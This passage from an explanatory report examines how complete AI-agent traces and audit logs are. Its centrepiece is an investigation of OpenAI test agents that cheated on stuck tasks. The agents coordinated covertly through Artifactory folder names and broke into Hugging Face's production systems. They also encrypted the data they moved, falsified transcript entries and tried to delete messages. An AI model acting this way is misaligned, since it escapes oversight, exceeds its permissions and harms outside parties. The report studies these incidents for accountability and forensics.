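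Tracing code can also put a tool call in the wrong place in the trace. Models often send their replies piece by piece, and the first piece may arrive thirty seconds before the last. If the code closes the span for the model call when the reply begins, tool calls from the rest of the reply appear beside the model call instead of beneath it. The trace looks complete, but it no longer shows which model call requested which tool.

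As a quick check for broken links, the post suggests counting the root spans in each session over five minutes. A healthy run should have one per turn, and four or eight would point to several breaks. The check can miss the worst cases because a worker that has lost its trace context may well have lost the session identifier too, and the count would then leave out its spans.

### Runs that wait for a person

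Some agents need a person's approval before they delete files or spend money. The answer may take seconds or a whole weekend, and by then the program that sent the request may no longer be running.

MCP's July version handles this with two requests. In the announcement's example, the server responds to a tool call by returning the question "Delete 3 files?" and a block of saved state. The client collects the answer, then sends the original call again with the answer and the saved state. Any copy of the server can handle this second request. The saved state in the example decodes to a step number and the names of three files, which is all the server needs to continue, but it doesn't include a trace identifier.

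Whether the approved deletion joins the original trace therefore depends on how the client stored the trace context. If the client kept it only in memory and its container restarted during the wait, the second request will probably start a new trace. The log will then contain a call that ended with a question and, perhaps two days later, an unconnected call that deleted three files. A client that stores the context with the pending question avoids this.

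The answer in the example is also just true or false. That is enough for the server, but an investigator will want to know who approved the deletion and what they saw on screen, and the client has to record both separately.

An optional extension to MCP lets a server answer a call to a long-running tool with a task handle, which the client uses to check on the work or cancel it. The new version no longer lets clients request a list of all tasks, because without sessions a server can't safely determine which tasks a client may see. If the handle is missing from the agent's log, an investigator can't recover it from the server through the protocol.

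### What OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out

Suppose every handoff works. The conventions for generative AI still allow a span to hold very little. The table applies OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood in April 2026, to the step in which subagent C queues the deletion:

| Information about the tool call | Status | Value in the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
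| Kind of operation | Required | "Execute a tool" |
| Type of error | Required if the call failed | None, since the call succeeded |
| Name of the tool | Recommended | The tool that queues deletions |
| Identifier of the call | Recommended if available | Distinguishes this call from parallel ones |
| Arguments | Opt-in | The 12,000 customer numbers |
| Result | Opt-in | The queue's confirmation |

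A span that recorded only that some tool had run would meet the requirements. OpenTelemetry only recommends creating the span, and it asks developers to add one by hand for any tool that automatic tracing doesn't cover. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.41 closed one of these gaps by requiring the span's name to include the tool's name.

Prompts and replies are opt-in too, like the model's instructions. This is sensible because such content is often private and bulky, and people allowed to read performance data are not always allowed to read customers' messages. For production systems with these concerns, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span.

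If a developer sets up such a store, the tracing library should send it the content even for requests that sampling drops, so the store could be more complete than the trace. Its weak point is the references to the stored content, because the April text still has a "TODO" in place of instructions for recording them. The Kube Agentic Networking proposal suggests identifying prompts by their hash. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not to recover a prompt that nobody kept.

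Content can also be present but hard to find, because software records it in different formats and under different names. To avoid disrupting existing users, OpenTelemetry told libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless someone opts in to the new one. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a user's complaint on the forum of the web company Vercel, reports that Vercel's AI library stored prompts under "ai.prompt.messages" instead of the conventional "gen_ai.input.messages". Monitoring tools that expected the conventional name needed an adapter to extract the prompts. An investigator who searches several agents' logs for one field name may therefore get results from only some of them.

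None of this was settled by late summer 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the software company TrueFoundry, the conventions still had the status "Development" and, as of August 21, had had no official release since moving to a separate repository. Meanwhile, more software is coming to rely on them. MCP's July version deprecates its own logging feature and points developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records, although the old feature will keep working in every version published within a year of that one.

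### What two reviews of the research found

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They concluded that researchers have paid more attention to how agents store and retrieve information than to how anyone can control, correct or delete it afterwards. They describe each stored item by six properties, including provenance, which covers the item's source, time and processing. They want provenance to survive when the agent merges the item with others, summarizes it and acts on the summary. A log entry that shows only when the item entered the agent's memory would not be enough for that.

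The survey describes its collection as an overview of the field, not a complete list. It also covers what researchers study, which may differ from what working agents record.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, covers 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, which it lists in 25 rows and rates by a fixed rule. None of them evaluates the complete provenance chain. The survey attributes this to a division of labour in which each field tests its own part. Research on attribution checks whether a source supports a claim but usually takes the source as given. Research on monitoring records events, security research tracks untrusted data through a run, and research on memory deals with storing and retrieving information.

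Those parts can't be added together, because evidence that supports an action is different from what caused it. Wang and colleagues note that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the clean-up, the query result led subagent C to delete 12,000 customers, but a blank date was no evidence that a customer had stopped ordering. A benchmark that checked only for supporting evidence could flag the deletion as unjustified without testing whether the log connected the deletion to the query.

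The finding has limits. Wang and colleagues started from 15 chosen works and followed citations in both directions, and no second person independently coded the results. They warn that works missing from their tables may still exist. Since 24 of the 71 works date from 2026, a suitable benchmark could also easily have appeared since the review. Still, a company choosing between agent frameworks can't expect today's standard benchmarks to show which one would connect a deletion to the instruction that caused it.

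### One developer's audit

Lydon, in *I Audited My AI Agents*, offers a rare count from a running system. Lydon's personal platform has eight agents that read data on a schedule and propose actions. Every decision gets a row in a database with an internal identifier, which proves that the agent ran. The prompts and replies go to Langfuse, a separate tracing tool. Weeks after setting it up, Lydon checked how many decisions from the past 30 days had a Langfuse trace:

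| Agent | Decisions | With a Langfuse trace |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 31,451 | 17% |
| Insight | 25,913 | 17% |
| Chronicler | 23,297 | 13% |
| Circle | 21,510 | 12% |
| Infra | 19,701 | 13% |
| Correlator | 2,594 | 100% |
| Planner | 2,592 | 100% |
| Keeper | 696 | 100% |

Lydon's main figure is about 13% coverage for the most-used agents. Pooling the rows for the five busiest agents gives 14.6%, and pooling all eight gives 18.5%. Averaging the eight percentages instead would give 46.5%, which is far too high because the three agents with full coverage made fewer than 5% of the decisions.

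Most of the gap arose because tracing was off by default, not because of concurrency or handoffs. No saved configuration file turned it on for the older code that ran the five busiest agents. Lydon suspects that the traced 12–17% followed manual restarts from a session where the setting happened to be on. With tracing off, the agents worked as usual, and the code printed a single warning when each process started. The dashboards counted decisions, and those counts looked normal. A separate fault affected some of the platform's older data-processing programs, which recorded their model calls without the surrounding context, so nobody could connect those calls to the run they came from.

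Each decision's row also stored whether tracing was on and, if not, why. This part of the design worked well because it let Lydon distinguish traces that nobody had tried to record from traces that had been lost, for example because an exporter's queue was full. Most logs don't allow that distinction. The prompts and replies for more than 100,000 decisions are still gone. Lydon plans to replay the important decisions but expects the new outputs to differ from the originals.

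Lydon tells other people who run agents that they have a very good chance of finding the same gap, but one hobby system can't support that prediction, especially when its owner wrote about it because the result was startling. A developer who ran the same query and found 99% coverage would have had less reason to publish. Defect reports have a similar bias. Each shows that a handoff failed in some version of a program, but there is no count of the runs in which it worked or of the failures nobody noticed.

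Framework developers could measure fairly easily how often spans arrive with the right parent. They could replace the model with a script that makes 1,000 tool calls, 50 at a time, through thread pools, subagents, tool servers, queues and approval steps. Because the script would determine each span's parent in advance, the developers could count how many spans arrive with the right one.

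## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: how complete the records of 1,200 agents were

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. From July 8, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, a store of software packages that they could all reach, by creating folders whose names were the messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran their own commands on its production systems from July 11, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI linked the intrusion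 to its own agents on July 20. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could establish and, unusually, measures how much of the record they had.

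They could measure completeness by comparing the agents' transcripts with a copy of the message board, which Artifactory had stored independently. Each posted message should appear both as a folder in Artifactory and as a tool call in an agent's transcript. The copy held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of those were fragments of about 6,000 shared files, and about 63,000 were individual messages.

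### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators visited three times, and OpenAI gave them more data each time:

| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | None |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

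The last column mixes two measures. The 30% covers only messages about the attack on Hugging Face, while the 90% covers everything agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. The increase is so large that this difference hardly matters.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much these transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author of only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the author of six of the 15. It then drew a sample of 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The true share was probably slightly higher, since any search misses some matches.

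With the same messages and transcripts, a more thorough search raised the result from three to six. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a record is missing.

Because most of the transcripts were missing, Wijk and colleagues also misread some of what they had. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was usually the name of an agent, but they took it for a phase of some large project. That agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The researchers were also unsure whether each name belonged to one agent throughout, since anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another, after which at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. Once the researchers had the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author and confirm that each name usually belonged to one agent.

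For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the board's address together with the two letters that marked a message. This added 1,196 transcripts, some of them already among the earlier 285, for a total of about 1,300. This implies that roughly 100 of the earlier transcripts did not match the new rule, although they had matched a search for signs of the intrusion. Some may have been false alarms, but the new rule would also miss any agent that helped with the attack without using the board.

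The figure of 1,200 agents has the same weakness, because it comes from that search and not from a separate count of everyone involved.

### Tracing 100 messages to the actions behind them

For the main test, the investigators drew 100 new messages from July 7 to July 13, leaving out file fragments. They had an AI agent search all 1,300 transcripts for the tool call that wrote each message, and told it to try other methods if the first search failed.

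The search found the exact tool call for 93 of the 100 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message, or had written a program that sent it, but not the action itself. It found no author for the remaining message. These totals come from the report's text. The published table lists seven messages with a known agent but no action, so its rows add up to 101.

The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 messages runs from about 86% to 97%, so the transcripts could be missing between one in thirty and one in seven of the actions behind messages. For the 99 messages with a known author, the interval is about 95% to 99.8%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is a fair best guess, but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. The intervals also assume that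 the AI agent that did the matching made no mistakes.

The test counts messages rather than agents. Each agent posted about 53 messages on average, but some coordinators posted hundreds. An agent that posted once had a 1 in 630 chance of appearing in the sample. If 1% of the messages came from agents without a transcript, there could be a dozen such agents of average activity, or many more that hardly posted.

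The test didn't cover actions that left no message on the board. Suppose an agent reads the board, runs forty commands on a Hugging Face server and posts one result. The test can check whether the transcript contains the tool call that posted the result, but it can't check for the forty commands because nothing on the board corresponds to them. If the transcript contains that call, it probably contains the commands too, because transcripts tended to lose whole stretches of work rather than scattered steps. The same inference can't be made for an agent that never posted, because it left no messages to sample.

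The test also could not detect agents that never used the board, because the board was both the source of the sample and the basis for choosing most of the transcripts. If fifty such agents had coordinated through another service, their transcripts would probably be missing and the result would still be 99 out of 100.

Artifactory's contents suggest that the agents did a lot without sending messages. In a random sample of the 18.8 million entries that lacked the agents' two-letter mark, over 90% appeared to come from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, for example by trying to reach pages about the test. Fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that these entries did not look like deliberate communication. That is a good reason to leave them out of a study of collaboration, but they would matter in an account of everything the agents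 did.

The investigators also compared the transcripts against the board. Software extracted about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages from the transcripts, but the investigators identified only about 69,000 messages and files on the board. They attribute some of the difference to duplicates but more of it to messages that appear only in the transcripts because agents tried to post them and couldn't, for instance because they were too long. Checking each of the extra messages might have revealed deletions from the board. The investigators instead searched the transcripts for attempts to delete messages, and found some but none that succeeded.

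### Where the rest of the activity went

Some transcripts stopped too early. Three of the untraced messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after their author's transcript had ended. A background program sent the last of these, and the investigators found the tool call that started it. The deletion job in the clean-up example leaves the same kind of gap, but in this message's case the investigators thought the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing. They couldn't rule out that the program had outlived the agent.

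The investigators don't know what fraction of transcripts were cut short. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, and all eleven agents that an AI classifier ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but did not examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm it. Traffic on the board also fell, which suggests that the agents stopped, not just their logging.

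Container resets caused another kind of loss. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI's systems sometimes returned to an earlier state. A reset also wiped the most recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but left the messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had lost its record this way. In its later reasoning, the agent mentions messages it had written but did not remember sending. Of the three records, only the board still held them.

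Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board. They took the resets whose length they could estimate with confidence, assumed the others were similar, and calculated that 7.5% of running time was lost. They then lowered the figure to 3–4% because they believed it overstated the loss of activity, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check that step. The message test had two losses in 100, which is consistent with the lower estimate, but a sample that small is compatible with any loss rate from about 0.6% to 7%.

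The 3–4% average also doesn't show when the losses occurred. The resets came in waves, with two of the larger ones late on July 10 and early on July 11. The agents' first successful technique against Hugging Face came at about 04:40 on July 11. The record may therefore be less complete than average for the hours just before the attack began to succeed, when an investigator would most want to know which agents were working on what.

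Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board didn't cover. The run's first message board, about five hours older than the main one, was in another part of Artifactory. Agents also passed files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't check it carefully, and their searches suggested that the channels outside Artifactory carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. However, there could be more channels, because they found one by accident while looking for deleted messages, after a search for other channels had missed it.

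OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By then, agents had held administrator permissions for about a day on the system that ran Artifactory, so they could have edited or deleted messages beforehand. The investigators thought this unlikely because agents had little reason to do it.

The records from before July 7 are much less complete. Agents had already used Artifactory as a message board earlier in the summer, but on July 6 OpenAI replaced that copy with a new one that had none of the old messages. The investigators received one transcript from before the replacement and no copy of the old message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company preserved the old system's storage, so the messages may still exist.

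Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, all of these falsifications were small tests. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report explains the difference.

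### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in sequence but gave only approximate times for the start and end of the run. That isn't enough to put different agents' actions in order. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated the times themselves.

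They estimated when each action occurred from clock readings that agents happened to see, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a web page whose header contains the current time. Software collected these readings and discarded any that contradicted the order of the transcript. It then spaced the actions between readings evenly in time.

Suppose an agent sees a clock at 10:00 and again at 10:10, and takes 20 steps in between. The method assigns 30 seconds to each step, so it estimates that the fifth step finished at 10:02:30. If the second step was a nine-minute download and the other 19 steps split the remaining minute equally, the fifth step finished at about 10:09:13, almost seven minutes later than estimated.

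To see how often such errors occur, the investigators hid one known clock reading at a time and estimated it from the readings around it. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% were under about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off.

Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. Clock readings tend to come in clusters, so a hidden reading usually had others close by, while an ordinary action might be far from any. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times for the ten that were clock readings were right to within a few seconds, and the estimates for the other ten, which fell between readings, were right to within a few minutes. Ten actions are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the errors for actions between readings are more relevant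 to someone using the timeline.

OpenAI was able to look up those 20 times, which also shows that exact times existed somewhere in its systems. They were missing from the transcripts it supplied because retrieving them all would have taken too long.

An error of a few minutes doesn't affect the broad story, in which agents found credentials one day and broke in the next, but it can change the apparent order of events that happened close together. In the clean-up example, the query and the repair were two seconds apart, so this method could easily reverse them. Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty when several agents seemed to have made the same discovery independently, and they acknowledged that inaccurate timestamps might explain the apparent order.

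Artifactory stamped every message on the board with a time, so an investigator can order the messages without estimates. A reply also happens after the message it answers, in Lamport's sense of "happened before", so a chain of questions and answers puts some of the actions around it in order. The estimates matter most for work that agents did without posting messages.

### Hugging Face's record of the same attack

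Hugging Face, the target of the attack, had also investigated it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Hugging Face published eleven days later, puts the number at about 17,600 actions, and its animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The actions run from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13 (UTC).

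Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions is only partly a second record of what the agents did. According to a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated test machine that belonged to a cloud company's customer, and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, then matched them with logs from its own servers. The server logs are independent evidence. The sandbox logs are also independent of OpenAI's transcripts, but they came from a machine the agents fully controlled, and Hugging Face recovered only "some" of them. The count therefore includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, with no estimate of how many are missing.

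The number can't be compared directly with OpenAI's records either. An action in Hugging Face's timeline might be a single command, while the transcripts also contain reasoning, reading and work on unrelated projects. The timing is easier to compare. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a second-hand summary, gives daily figures that add up to exactly 17,613:

| Date | Actions recovered by Hugging Face | Events in the transcripts and on the board |
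|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Agents gain control of the outside sandbox |
| July 10 | 1,135 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Agents break in; traffic on the board peaks |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Many agents stop at about 01:30 |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

Both records show the same rise and fall. This is reassuring, because a large gap in either would probably have made them differ on at least one day.

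The two companies' records differ most in how well they identify who acted. On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an automated system had attacked it from many short-lived sandboxes, but not which model was behind the attack. Even its later timeline refers mostly to "the agent", in the singular. OpenAI's transcripts separate the 700 agents that took part. Hugging Face's server logs could not have done that unless the agents had identified themselves. However, Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face.

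No trace identifier connected the two companies' logs, so they had to match them using distinctive data that happened to appear on both sides, and a more careful attacker would have left less of it. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same storage account.

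Some of the logged content was also unreadable at first, because the agents had split up and encrypted much of the data they moved. Hugging Face used an AI model to decode most of it. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and decoding the data revealed the rest. An investigator who stopped at the first search would have replaced only a quarter of the stolen credentials, despite having every relevant log entry.

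The two records also suggest different motives. Hugging Face concluded from its own record that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the scoring worked and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' attempts. The commands look the same either way, so keeping agents' reasoning in the log could help distinguish the motives. This incident is weak evidence for that, because OpenAI, which had all the transcripts, also describes the attack as an attempt to get solutions. The investigators also found the two motives hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications carefully.

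Accounts of the incident can differ even on simple facts. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 that day. Both may be right if only two had worked by the time the agent first posted about them, but a reader can't tell which number to use.

### Disputes over scope and access

Outsiders had asked for more information than the two companies provided at first. Fortune (2026) pointed out on July 29 that key dates in the story were still missing. noze called Hugging Face's timeline one party's account and noted that no independent source had confirmed it.

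The METR and Redwood investigation met part of that demand. It covered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, on the grounds that agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on June 26 and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on July 13. That period left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The investigation also did not cover the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. METR had previously published what such an investigation should cover, and this one omitted three of those topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other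 circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

The 90% coverage therefore applies to one week of one board, and not to records of what OpenAI's staff knew. Bruce Schneier, who writes the security blog quoted above, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud. The answer would depend partly on decisions like one made on June 27, when, according to OpenAI's report, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in an ExploitGym test and concluded that they didn't need to stop it. An investigation of the agents' transcripts can't establish why the staff reached that conclusion.

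OpenAI also limited what the investigators could see and publish. They could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves, and they couldn't run the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version.

Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting. They think OpenAI was forthcoming and set an excellent precedent.

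How the investigators got the data gives some support to both sides. On August 3, they proposed a broader set of records. OpenAI replied that collecting everything would take much longer, and the investigators agreed to continue with the 285 transcripts as long as they could describe the gaps. The message test then showed that those transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity, and within days OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more. Measuring the first set kept the investigators from publishing a much less accurate account, but they needed OpenAI's consent to get the rest.

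The records were also far too long for three people to read. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and a person would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

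Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published a month after their report, used only traces that the agents had left in public. It still describes many previously unreported behaviours, including agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face. Some of these behaviours may already have been in the 1,300 transcripts.

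## Audit logs that stopped recording unnoticed

Wijk and colleagues knew they had only part of the agents' record, and they could check it against the message board. People who read a provider's audit log usually have no such check and tend to assume the log is complete. This kind of log records who made changes to an account, such as creating a key or widening a permission. In the clean-up example, it might show who had allowed the worker to delete customers. OpenAI and Microsoft have both lost entries from such logs without any attack, while the services kept working.

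### Three months of missing entries at OpenAI

Agents and other programs that use OpenAI's models identify themselves to its API Platform with keys. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service behind the platform into several smaller ones. According to OpenAI, one of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish audit events to Kafka, a message queue. The service still made the changes customers requested, but it dropped the audit events for those changes.

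An unrelated fault in the same publishing path disrupted the monitoring that should have raised an alarm, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. The loss continued until customers reported it. OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on February 19, 2026, and had a fix running by 19:04. The problem had lasted between 81 and 110 days, depending on when in November it began. Engineers found the cause in OpenAI's diagnostic logs, which contained the failed attempts to write to Kafka.

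The fault affected 18 types of event, all of them administrative:

| Changes to | Events affected |
|---|---|
| API keys | Created, updated, deleted |
| Service accounts (identities for programs) | Created, updated, deleted |
| Projects | Created, updated, deleted |
| Users | Added, updated, deleted |
| Invitations | Sent, accepted, deleted |
| Rate limits | Updated, deleted |
| The organization's settings | Updated |

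Correcting the setting did not recover the events already lost, so OpenAI looked for another record of the same changes. On February 20 it asked the team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a detailed history of changes to the database, but none was available. OpenAI's own systems for copying database changes had not kept all of them. On February 22 the company began rebuilding what it could from the data it still had.

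A database normally stores the current state of its records, not their history. For all six types of update in the table, OpenAI could restore only the latest update to each item. Suppose someone raised a project's rate limit on December 3, so that an agent could send far more requests, and lowered it on December 5. The restored log would contain only the second change, which looks harmless on its own.

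Every restored entry also lacks its actor field. OpenAI's reference documentation, *Audit logs*, explains that this field normally shows whether a change came from a logged-in session or an API key, and that it can include the user's email address, the session's network address, or the service account behind the key. OpenAI had stored these details nowhere else, so they cannot be recovered. An investigator may be able to establish that someone deleted a key in January, but not whether an administrator did it in a browser or an agent did it through a service account.

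OpenAI advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management records. It is also adding the actor to the objects in its database, to provide a second source if logging fails again. But if each object holds only its most recent actor, earlier actors will still be unrecoverable, for the same reason that earlier updates were.

### A deadlock in Microsoft's log collector

Microsoft lost cloud security logs in September 2024 because of a concurrency fault in the program its services use to collect them. This collector saves log events in a local cache and uploads them to a central platform. Microsoft calls it a "monitoring agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.

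The collector's threads have to coordinate, because an instruction to use a different upload address can arrive while an upload is in progress. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* reproduces the explanation from Microsoft's post-incident review. After Microsoft changed its logging service to deal with a limit in that service, some collectors received new upload addresses in rapid succession while still sending data to the original one, and their upload threads gradually deadlocked.

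In a deadlock, each thread waits for something that another one holds, so none of them can continue. Here is one way it could happen in a collector:

1. The uploading thread takes control of the connection.
2. Another thread locks the address in order to change it.
3. The uploading thread needs to read the address, so it waits for the lock.
4. The other thread needs the connection to be free before it can finish, so it waits too.

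Neither thread has crashed or logged an error. A test that changed the address only between uploads would pass every time. Microsoft followed its usual precautions when releasing the change and still missed the problem.

The rest of the collector worked normally and kept saving events to the cache. Restarting the collector cleared the deadlock, and it then uploaded whatever the cache held. But a full cache overwrites its oldest data. If a cache holds two days of events and uploads stop for five days, the restart recovers the last two days, and the first three are lost. OpenTelemetry's exporter instead loses events from the end of a long stall.

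The trouble began at around 23:00 UTC on September 2, according to the passages of the review quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks*. Microsoft detected it on September 5 and had a workaround in place by September 19, which was to keep restarting the collectors or the servers they ran on. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*, written by a security company, lists the affected products and dates:

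| Product | What was incomplete | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra (user accounts and sign-ins) | Sign-in and activity logs | September 5 to October 3 |
| Sentinel (security monitoring) | Security alerts | September 5 to October 3 |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | September 5 to October 3 |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | September 7 to 20 |
| Azure Logic Apps | Platform logs | September 8 to 20 |
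| Azure Trusted Signing | Records of software signatures | September 8 to 27 |
| Power Platform | Reports, with minor discrepancies | September 9 to 19 |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | September 14 to 29 |

The staggered starting dates are consistent with a fault that jammed collectors gradually. Virtual Desktop began to lose data nine days after Microsoft detected the problem. Because only some collectors jammed, the logs lost some entries but not all, and a customer who searched for sign-ins would still have found some.

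Trusted Signing also undercharged its customers, because it counted signatures for billing from the same incomplete records. If it had kept a separate count for billing, comparing that count with the log would have shown how many entries were missing.

Microsoft notified customers on October 3, a month after the loss began, according to cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), an archive of such notices. Only a global administrator or someone with a special privacy role could open the notice. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing. Both accounts could be true if administrators received the notice and didn't pass it on.

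Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft planned to monitor the health of its logging and close gaps in its end-to-end tests. An end-to-end test would follow an event from the service that produced it to the customer's log, so it could catch a stuck upload that a check on the collector alone might miss.

### Changes to AI agents that left no entry

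Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative changes that it logs in Copilot Studio, its product for building AI agents. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog were working on something else when they noticed that some of these changes were missing from the logs. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), they checked by creating an agent, changing its settings, sharing it and publishing it, then waiting 24 hours in case the entries were delayed.

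Four types of change left no entry:

- changing how users have to log in to the agent
- changing the settings for App Insights, which can record the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of it

The App Insights gap is the most awkward for an investigator. If someone had switched off the recording of conversations, the logs would contain neither the conversations nor an entry for the change, so they would look the same as if nobody had used the agent.

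Microsoft reproduced the problem in September, and all four types of change appeared in the log when Datadog tested again in October. By November 13, changes to login and App Insights settings were missing again. In January 2026 one of them appeared some of the time. On March 2, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

Microsoft did not tell Datadog the cause, so there's no good reason to call this a concurrency fault as well. An entry that appears only sometimes could depend on timing or on which server handles the request. The October test shows that one successful check proves little about an intermittent fault. It is also unknown when the gap first opened, since August 29 is only the date Datadog noticed it.

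Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and other activity there during the gap. This can narrow down who might have changed an agent, but not what they changed. For customers affected by OpenAI's loss, the restored logs show changes but not who made them.

### When no news looks like good news

Someone who has only the log can't tell whether it stopped recording or nothing happened. This is harder to notice for administrative changes because they are rare. If an organization deletes an API key about twice a year, at random times, it has a 61% chance of deleting none in any given three months. Even an administrator who checked the list of deletions every week would therefore not find it unusual for the list to be empty.

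The provider can notice a loss much more easily. If 10,000 such organizations lost their deletion events, about 55 entries a day would disappear from the provider's total, and a single day with none would be conclusive evidence of a failure. OpenAI nevertheless learned of its loss from customers. It has since started monitoring the volume of each event type separately. In a combined total, the loss of a rare event type can go unnoticed among more frequent ones.

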